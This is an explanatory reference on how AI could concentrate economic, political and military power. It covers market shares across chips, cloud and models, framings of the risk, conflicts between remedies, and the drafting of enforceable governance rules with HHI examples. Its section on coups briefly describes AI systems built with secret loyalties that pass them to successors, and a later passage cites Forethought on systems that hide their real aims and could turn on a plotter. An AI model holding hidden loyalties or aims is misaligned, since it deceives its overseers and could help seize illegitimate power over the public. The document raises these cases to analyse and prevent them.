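# Turning the fear of AI-concentrated power into governance demands: lessons from telecommunications, drug and nuclear regulation

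## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) concentrates power when it enables a few companies, officials or states to gain power that others can no longer effectively contest. This covers very different situations, from a chipmaker that can charge whatever it wants to a general who can stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to take part.

### Power and its concentration

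Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power in this sense is relative, so an actor can gain it without growing stronger if the people who might resist grow weaker. For example, workers lose the threat of a strike when a machine can do their jobs.

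Economic power is control over money, work and the things other people need. Political power is control over government, including who makes the laws, who enforces them and against whom. Military power is the ability to use or threaten force. Informational power, which Stead and Hobbs call epistemic, is influence over what people know and believe, through censorship, persuasion or the ranking of what they see on a screen. Each form can be used to gain the others, as when a rich company pays for lobbying or a government takes over a broadcaster.

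Most large undertakings today need many people, who can refuse to take part. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, cites the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak and the 1.5 million who work at Amazon. It describes power today as very unequal but still dispersed. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

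Stead and Hobbs use the word "extreme" only for a scenario with three parts. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor might acquire this power through a lead in AI software. The lead could build up over years, or appear suddenly if AI systems began to improve their own successors. Someone could also gain it overnight by hacking the systems, as could a government by seizing them. Control of chips and data centres could give an actor the same advantage. An actor could also gain it by being better able to use AI that everyone has. For example, a state with a large security service gains more from surveillance software than its citizens do.

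Entrenchment is the least familiar part. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have depended on boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace these people. Ordinary people would also lose leverage if armies, offices and tax collection no longer depended on them. A ruler's death, which has ended many regimes, might change less if the ruler's values persisted in the AI systems that ran the state.

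This is a demanding standard. A successful coup in one country would probably not meet it, and 80,000 Hours likewise treats such a coup as at most a step towards the extreme case. A company that grew enormously rich while courts, elections and competitors continued to function would probably not meet it either. Market shares are therefore evidence only about the first part, acquiring power. Experts also disagree about which route from there is the most dangerous.

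### What frontier AI is made from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to such a model. Compute means the computing hardware and operations used to train and run the model. Skilled people combine the three inputs. During training, thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can then run many copies of the model at once.

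Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access, which lets them set the price, watch for misuse and cut customers off.

Compute is much easier to control than model weights, which, like data and algorithms, are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier training run needs so many of them, and so much electricity, that outsiders can find the site and estimate its capacity. A supplier can also refuse to sell chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is an especially effective point for governments to intervene, but they list the centralisation of power among the risks of doing so. The physical properties that help governments regulate AI through compute also give leverage to any company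 or state that dominates the supply of chips.

### Who holds each layer

The AI industry has five layers. Some companies design chips and others manufacture them. Cloud companies buy the chips, put them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers train models on it, and applications such as chatbots bring the models to users.

Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. Stead and Hobbs put its share at 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. Its share is smaller when measured by computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped from April to June, and Google 25.4%.

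Both figures can be right. Google has built its chips mainly for its own data centres, and Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, has valued them at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. The database values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Shares by value calculated this way therefore overstate Nvidia's share of the world's computing capacity. Computing power is a better measure of who can train and run AI.

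Nvidia's lead is also shrinking. It supplied 70–90% of AI chips during the boom, but its share has fallen over the last year or so, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026). A JPMorgan analysis, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, found that Nvidia's share of leading developers' agreements for future computing has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. One developer told the bank that moving its models onto chips from AMD, a rival designer, used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days because AI models do the engineering. Government policy caused much of the decline in China, where US export controls restricted Nvidia's supplies and Beijing promoted domestic chips. Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese AI-chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to The Standard's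 *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

The number of competitors is a poor guide to how concentrated a market is. GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report* (2026) counts 151 companies that offer AI processors, but Epoch AI estimates that two of them supplied nearly 88% of the computing power in the same quarter.

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated, and becoming more so. Stead and Hobbs write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. An industry count for 2022, reported by the trade site Tom's Hardware, found that Taiwan made 69% of logic chips on processes finer than 10 nanometres and South Korea made the other 31%. The 90% figure may use a narrower definition of "most advanced" or a later date. A current and well-documented figure is TSMC's share of revenue among firms that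 make chips to other companies' designs, which Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts at 75%, up from 66% two years earlier, with Samsung second at 6%. That figure covers older and simpler chips as well as those for AI.

TSMC has challengers. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same factories in Taiwan.

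According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta owned roughly 10%, which leaves about 61% for the other four and less than that for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The data therefore don't support Stead and Hobbs's claim about the cloud layer, that these three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

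Two published figures resemble the claim. Epoch AI has itself written of "about two-thirds", but for the five companies. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but that spending covers cloud services of every kind, and AI accounts for only around a third of the market. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) puts their third-quarter shares at 26%, 19% and 16%, or 61% in all. Some of that six-point drop may come from a change in who counts as a cloud provider, since AI developers now appear in the rankings, but newer companies such as CoreWeave are also taking business from established ones.

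Even after that correction, AI compute is still concentrated. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little of the hardware they use, so ownership of AI chips doesn't show who is using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. It gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, converting every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on its rated peak speed.

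| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain, and compute is only a rough guide to model quality. Still, no single developer was far ahead of the others. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

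Computing power could become more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding it faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total, including theirs, triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because chip production would have to speed up enormously to support it.

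There are fewer good figures for applications, and user numbers are the best available. OpenAI's products serve around one billion people. Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Informational power would show first in this layer, because so many people now put their questions to a handful of systems.

Looking at each layer separately understates the position of a company that works in several. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, runs the third-largest cloud, trains frontier models and has its own chatbot. It also rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. AI developers have also moved into cloud services. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also rented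 an entire data centre from SpaceX's AI arm, another direct competitor.

### How far open weights spread power

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the frontier by some months. According to the JPMorgan analysis, they account for a large share of the text that AI models process. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this adoption a security risk.

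Open weights take power away from the leading developers and spread control over models, but they leave control of chips and cloud computing much as it was. A customer who holds a copy of a model can alter it, and the developer cannot raise the price of that copy or withdraw it. The copy still needs chips to run on, and many users will rent those from the same few cloud companies, which host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers themselves increasingly use American-designed chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

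How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. If models improve steadily, followers will soon have what the leader has today. But if the leader's AI begins to do the research that produces its successor, those few months could grow into a lead that nobody closes. 80,000 Hours takes that possibility seriously, but also allows that such a feedback loop might never start, or might lose momentum and let the others catch up.

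### Size, market power and unaccountable control

People who complain that an AI company is "too powerful" may mean any of three things. One is size. At the end of 2025 Meta was very large without leading in frontier AI. It owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, but it used much of that compute to choose advertisements and posts for its social networks, and Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier laboratory probably had less compute than OpenAI did.

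Market power is the ability to keep prices well above costs without losing customers to a competitor. Nvidia is the company most likely to have it. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, its revenue was $96.2 billion, and it kept 75% of that after the direct cost of what it sold, according to the business site Verdict. That margin could also be a temporary result of selling a better product during a shortage. Developers are gradually moving to other chips, which suggests that the margin will shrink somewhat.

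Control is unaccountable when nobody can check, refuse or remove the person in charge. 80,000 Hours gives the example of military AI systems trained to obey a head of state rather than the law. This danger would not show up in statistics on chips or cloud spending, because that head of state might govern a small country, own no shares in any AI company and sell nothing.

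## How has the fear been framed, and who disputes it?

The fear that AI will concentrate power has four recurring versions: companies will dominate markets and politics, a small group will seize a state, ordinary people will lose their bargaining power, or one country will dominate the rest. Fear of a company with a billion customers calls for different remedies than fear of a president with an army of obedient robots.

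### Companies that dominate markets and politics

*Artificial Power* (2025), by the American research group AI Now Institute, criticizes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the AI developers that depend on them. These firms entered the AI boom with data, computing infrastructure and money, and the industry's belief that bigger models are better favors whoever already has all three. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, adds that the firms have steered research for over a decade by influencing which careers pay and what brings prestige at leading conferences.

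*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI industry's supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who described how market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, and how the two then reinforce each other.

In *AI's railroad to corruption* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman compares AI to the American railroads, on which the United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI data centres will reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. The railroad era made a few industrialists extremely rich, and they formed trusts that charged monopoly prices and bribed politicians to ignore it. However, the sums alone are weak evidence that AI will have similar political effects. A railroad company could make a farmer's land valuable or worthless by choosing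 where to put a station, and the farmer could not move the track. The comparison depends on whether customers will be similarly stuck with their AI company.

*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) argues that personal agents, AI systems that shop, send emails and make bookings for their users, could strengthen the largest technology companies. Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly. He accepts that models are becoming interchangeable, but expects agents to lock users in. An agent that knows someone's tastes and can act through their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Meta bundles its own with WhatsApp and Instagram. A dominant agent would stand between buyers and sellers, so its owner could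 charge sellers heavy commissions or steer buyers towards whatever paid best. This is still a prediction, and von Thun concedes that the market for agents is competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear.

The proposed remedies would break up corporate power or impose duties on it. The AI Now Institute wants workers to organise, legislators to set firm limits on the most harmful uses, and governments to break up big companies. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* would regulate cloud computing as a public utility, with fair access for everyone. Von Thun would make agents interoperable, so that people can switch easily, and require them to act in their users' interests. Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), would accept a weaker duty that lets an agent work for a corporation as long as its users understand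 this.

None of this depends on superhuman AI. The AI Now Institute treats artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, as a myth that serves the companies claiming to build it. It argues that AI gives the organisations that deploy it power over the people it is used to judge, whether or not it works well. The institute's 2025 remark that the technology often doesn't work is dated now that AI agents run errands, but more capable AI would make its argument about power stronger.

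The fear has also spread beyond campaigners. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a few AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the technology's gains, according to The Tribune's *AI's biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told The Economist that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business were gaining too much control and that governments should oversee them, as BolNews' *Bill Gates Warns of AI Power Concentration* (2026) reports.

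### A small group that seizes a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a more deliberate danger, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power using AI in place of human supporters. The people most likely to attempt such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

A leader could concentrate power in several ways, such as by filling the army or the civil service with AI systems that openly obey that leader. Forethought gives the example of a government that rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. The government has trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but has not specified which takes priority when the two conflict.

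A company chief could instead make AI systems secretly loyal to one person or group. The chief would order an obedient AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, and each generation would pass it on until secretly loyal systems were controlling weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, hack military robots or plan a more conventional coup.

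A coup might not need many machines. The 80,000 Hours profile, also by Hadshar, cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 troops deposed the president. Such plots succeed when the rest of the armed forces do not intervene. But Dahomey was a young and unstable state, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The main question is whether AI would change that.

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and cyber attack. Loyal systems are dangerous only if governments or armies also deploy them. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. A coup would be more likely if one company were far ahead of the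 others, but the argument doesn't assume such a lead.

Forethought's remedies limit what AI systems will do and who can command them, for example by auditing models for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers.

### People who are no longer needed

Ordinary people could lose power without anyone plotting against them. 80,000 Hours and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe how this could follow from companies and governments choosing the cheaper worker. Power would pass to whoever owned the AI systems, and to officials who no longer needed the public. The argument is a chain:

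1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. This is a forecast, and a shaky one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2047. Asked when AI would have automated all occupations, the same researchers reached 50% only in 2116. The two questions are so similar that the gap suggests the answers depend heavily on wording.
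2. Wages fall, and income moves from workers to owners. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. This step is an economic forecast. Wages could rise instead, at least for a while, if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck.
3. Governments come to rely on AI companies for their revenue. They would then lose a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. This is an inference about incentives, and states that live on oil offer some evidence for it: they depend little on taxing their citizens, and many are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.
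4. Soldiers and strikers lose their veto, because machines can fight, police the streets and keep the economy running. This rests on forecasts about robots, and on governments deciding to use them.
5. Elections continue but matter less. Technology might change so fast that votes came too late to influence it, while lobbying and misinformation distorted the votes themselves. This is a political forecast, and it has the least evidence behind it.

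The chain can occur with only partial automation, which still weakens the workers it affects, but each step has to happen faster than society responds. A government could tax AI companies and share the proceeds while citizens still had jobs and votes to bargain with. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, so protection against this kind of disempowerment has to be political.

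Voting has rarely been people's only leverage over their governments, which have also needed their work, taxes and military service. Nobody knows how well democracy would hold up without that need. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, while people can still withhold something governments need. MacAskill and Moorhouse would use the time to set up institutions that keep frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries.

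### One country ahead of the rest

A country gains power over others when it controls something they need. *Artificial Intelligence* describes research on how a dominant state can coordinate threats across its economic relationships to extract concessions. With AI, the usual candidates for the dominant state are the United States and China.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes the concern that the global south is "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the north. Governments and companies with those resources could react much faster than those without them. Rich countries worry as well, and the Open Markets Institute has published proposals for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign digital infrastructure.

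MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more extreme possibility, in which a small lead grows into overwhelming economic superiority. Suppose that country A is always one period ahead of country B on the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy's size at time t is exp(t), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power t. A then stays about 2.7 times as large as B forever. Now suppose that AI makes growth itself accelerate, so that an economy's size is exp(t²). The ratio between the two becomes:

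exp((t + 1)² − t²) = exp(2t + 1)

A is about 20 times as large as B at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though B follows the same path one period later.

This toy example leaves out the chance that B speeds up by copying, buying or stealing A's technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a country would need to start with more than half of world GDP to outgrow the world, be willing to give up gains from trade, and have enough internal discipline to stop its technology from spreading. No country has much more than a quarter of world GDP today.

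The leader might also make a temporary advantage last by claiming scarce minerals, power-generation sites or resources in space before others could. A coup in the leading country could make its plotters dominant abroad as well as at home. To prevent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

### Where the remedies conflict

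Gates wants governments to oversee AI because a few executives have too much power. To someone who fears a coup, a government with authority over every frontier model is itself a danger. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that more government oversight might make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power among people, states, companies and AI, notes that states often bypass democratic checks in emergencies, and that the extra authority can become permanent.

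Whether oversight would help an ambitious president concentrate power depends on what it allows. The power to inspect models and publish the findings would help little, but the power to direct a developer, or to merge all the developers into one national project, could be all the president needs. Forethought recommends more oversight even though it fears heads of state. But it would build up expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and it would avoid a single centralised project unless other risks made one necessary.

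Fear of a foreign rival can also strengthen companies at home. A government that fears falling behind China has a reason to subsidise its largest AI developers and avoid regulating them, and the AI Now Institute contends that the race is already being used to justify both in the United States.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, thinks that such "national champions" would fail to meet their own goals, because centralised systems are good at catching up with existing technology but poor at exploring what comes next. Officials in Moscow planned the work of Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, while American inventors moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once. Japan's closely coordinated firms excelled at refining hardware but then missed the shift to software. These cases fit the theory well, but the countries differed in many other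 ways, so the cases can't show how much of the failure was due to centralisation.

Similarly, protecting a developer's systems against tampering makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty, but also slows the spread of AI to everyone else. 80,000 Hours expects such protection to reduce the concentration of power on balance.

### Will power stay spread out anyway?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes the view of some legal scholars that AI tends towards monopoly as the railroads did. A natural monopoly arises where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit this definition, because training a frontier model is very expensive and answering one more question costs very little. Users might add to the leader's advantage by supplying data that improve the model and so attract more users.

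Goldstein and Salib dispute both parts. They argue that the leader's advantage is brief, because a competitor can match today's best model six months later at a fraction of the cost. Developers also now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in virtual environments and training strengthens whatever worked. Engineers build those environments, so a huge user base matters less than it did. Some market power may also be good, because the prospect of profit encourages innovation. For now, they suggest doing nothing.

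Their argument covers models but leaves out chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers have more control. Von Thun could accept the whole argument and still worry about agents. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins, yet are immensely powerful. A competitive market therefore wouldn't settle the political question of these companies' power.

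On innovation, Frey draws nearly the opposite lesson from history, noting that start-ups thrived after American competition policy forced IBM to sell software separately from hardware. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise says that AI's expected productivity gains depend largely on markets that stay open to newcomers and let users switch cheaply. The opposing views on innovation are compatible if firms are rewarded for inventing with a temporary lead, but block further invention once that lead becomes entrenched.

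80,000 Hours gives broader reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may turn out to be less useful for persuasion or research than people fear. Voters, journalists and most of today's powerful people would fight to keep their influence. Anyone planning a coup might also worry that the AI would turn on them. Its main reply is that institutions that could adapt over decades may have only a few years. Distrust of AI is also an unreliable safeguard because, as Forethought points out, a system that hid its real aims could help a plotter seize power and then take it from the plotter.

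### Might concentration make AI safer?

A sole developer would have no competitor to race against and less temptation to skimp on safety. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. And if one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other.

80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously and is unsure whether concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall. But there is no sole developer today, and competing to become one could make everybody more reckless. Regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks without handing control to anyone.

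In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) find that competition can push developers to release systems early and test them less. It doesn't have to, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable products push the other way. Open Markets Institute analysts Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao argue that competing companies could coordinate on safety through a standards body under government supervision, without an exemption from competition law.

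Life under concentrated power might be comfortable. AI could make people rich while giving them no say, and rulers who didn't fear losing power would have less reason to imprison their critics. But everyone would depend on the rulers' goodwill, and people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits.

### Could the warnings do harm?

Warnings about power grabs might provoke some of them. Officials and executives who believe that their rivals are preparing to seize power may try to seize it first, and detailed scenarios could give the idea to people who had not considered it. 80,000 Hours calls the subject "a bit of a minefield" and advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. For those who do, it recommends calmer language and projects that would be hard to use in a power grab, such as audits and transparency measures.

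All this is conjecture about how powerful people would react. Still, it is a reason to favour demands that bind everyone in the same position, because a rule that restrains only one's rivals looks like a bid for power.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different difficulty, that concentration alone doesn't show catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how the influence would become harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. Spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe either, since somebody would still have to monitor and govern its dangerous capabilities.

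This sets a burden of proof but doesn't refute the fear. Forethought tries to meet that burden by describing how AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part. But many governance demands can be justified without meeting it in full. For example, a regulator can act against a company that exploits its customers without proving that humanity would never recover.

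### Is anything short of a ban enough?

Perhaps nothing would prevent AI from concentrating power. If one developer's AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, that developer might decide what happened next. The people best placed to prevent this may expect to gain from it. 80,000 Hours replies that most powerful people would lose if somebody else won, so they have a reason to restrain one another. Anyone who becomes confident of winning has less reason to do so, which suggests that agreements will be easier to reach before there is a clear leader.

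Some people conclude that the only adequate remedy is for governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), at least until someone knows how to make it safe. A ban is attractive because nobody can monopolise a system that hasn't been built.

The ban would leave corporate dominance in place. AI less capable than the kind it covers might also be enough to replace most soldiers and workers, in which case the ban would have to start earlier, perhaps with AI that only matched human abilities. Governments would have to enforce it by monitoring the world's largest concentrations of compute, which could itself centralise power.

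## What must a demand specify before anyone can enforce it?

Bill Gates, the AI Now Institute and 80,000 Hours disagree about who threatens to dominate AI, but all of them could accept the sentence "no one should have too much control over AI". It is easy to agree on because it doesn't specify what any official should do. A governance demand, by contrast, is a request for a named body to impose or accept a duty that somebody can check and enforce.

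This reference uses six questions to tell the two apart. They are its own drafting tool, not a legal standard.

1. Who must act? A demand addressed to "society" leaves everyone free to wait for someone else.
2. What must they do? The answer should be an act, such as publishing a test result, or a ban on one, such as signing a certain kind of contract.
3. What triggers the duty? A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a rule into force, such as a company's size.
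4. How does anyone check compliance? Outsiders need evidence that the organisation can't simply make up.
5. What follows a breach? Without a consequence, the rule is only a request.
6. What stops the enforcer from abusing the power? An agency strong enough to restrain Google is also worth capturing.

A promise can answer the first two questions but not the rest. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

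The blogger still believes that some training run was delayed. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk gave outsiders some assurance, even without an inspector.

### Rewriting one vague sentence

"No one" covers Nvidia, the American president and a student with a laptop, and no single rule could sensibly bind all three. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, enforces the rule against companies that own or rent AI compute in the United States. The sentence then becomes "no company may have too much control over AI compute".

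That still describes a condition, and a company told to have less control would have to guess what to change. A company can gain control over compute by signing supply contracts that shut competitors out. The second draft therefore bars companies from signing contracts that forbid a chip supplier to sell to anyone else.

Now the rule is too broad. It would catch a start-up that paid for a custom chip and doesn't want the supplier to sell the same design to others. The rule needs a threshold, say 25% of the AI compute installed in the country. The 25% is only an illustration, and a legislature would need evidence for whatever number it chose. The legislature would also have to define who "has" the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Here they count for both companies, because Google can withdraw them and Anthropic decides what to run on them.

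The FTC could check compliance by requiring the company and its suppliers to file their contracts separately and comparing the two sets, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. The penalty should increase with the company's size. A fixed fine of $1 million would be trivial for a company the size of Nvidia, which took in that much about every 80 seconds in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

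That leaves the enforcer. The FTC could threaten companies that had annoyed the president and ignore the contracts of the president's friends. A Supreme Court decision has made this easier to imagine, because it left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The final draft therefore limits the FTC's discretion and lets others act if it does nothing:

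> A company that owns or rents more than 25% of the AI compute installed in the United States on 31 December may not, during the following year, sign or enforce a contract that forbids a chip supplier from selling to anyone else. Any such clause is void, and a company that signs one must pay 1% of its annual revenue. The company and its suppliers must each send the FTC every contract for AI chips within 30 days of signing it. The FTC may grant no exemptions and must publish its reasons for every decision. The company can appeal to a court, and a competitor that loses supplies because of such a clause can sue without waiting for the FTC.

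An official could enforce this, but it's much narrower than the original sentence and doesn't cover presidents or secretly loyal AI systems. A company could also evade it by ordering a supplier's entire output without an exclusivity clause, so a further draft would have to address that. Turning all of "too much control" into law would take many such rules, each with its own trigger.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

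A 25% trigger looks at one company at a time. Competition agencies usually want to know how concentrated a whole market is, and their standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% adds 16 times as much as the firm with 10%. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with hundreds of tiny firms scores close to zero.

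If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger of firms with shares a and b always raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. Here the increase is 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the section on market concentration in the current American merger guidelines of 2023, defines a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. A market of five equal firms would have an HHI of 2,000. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. They presume the same if it raises the index by that much and gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example easily meets the first condition but just misses the second, because the merged firm has exactly 30%.

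Either way, the companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that the merger would not harm competition. The further the figures are above the thresholds, the stronger that evidence has to be.

The thresholds were higher under the 2010 guidelines, when the presumption required an HHI above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). A merger that raised a market's HHI from 2,050 to 2,200 would trigger the presumption under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones. The 2023 guidelines cite "experience and evidence" for the change but don't present any there. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites the 2023 guidelines as the agencies' position.

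The HHI has advantages as a trigger because the formula is public, judges have used it for decades, and a company can calculate the result before it signs anything. But the result depends on what counts as the market. Epoch AI has estimated the compute that five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. If those five are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If the market is all AI compute, of which they probably used less than half, they contribute at most about 550 points between them, and the total depends on how concentrated the remaining users are.

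The Department of Justice faced this choice in February 2026, when it let Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo platforms, merge without conditions. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the decision to a broad view of the market, in which AI image generators compete with photo libraries.

The presumption also applies only to mergers, so a company that reached 90% of a market by outselling its competitors would not trigger it. Some deals that work like mergers would also not reach the agencies in time. Nvidia announced a $20 billion arrangement to license technology from Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models, and hire its leaders. Companies must notify the agencies before buying shares or assets above a certain size, but many deals that combine a non-exclusive licence with job offers don't require notice. The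 FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies had designed some of these deals to avoid the notice requirement.

### What market shares leave out

Suppose the firm with 40% in the example has an independent board that can dismiss its chief executive, and the founder then buys enough votes to control the board. The HHI stays at 3,000, although one person now controls the whole firm. For someone worried about a coup, that change could matter more than the merger of the two smallest firms.

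The index also omits unreleased models, because a model that nobody can buy has no market share. Anthropic has published results for three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A developer can use an unreleased model to write software or train a successor, and so extend its lead, but the HHI could stay the same until the developer sells the model.

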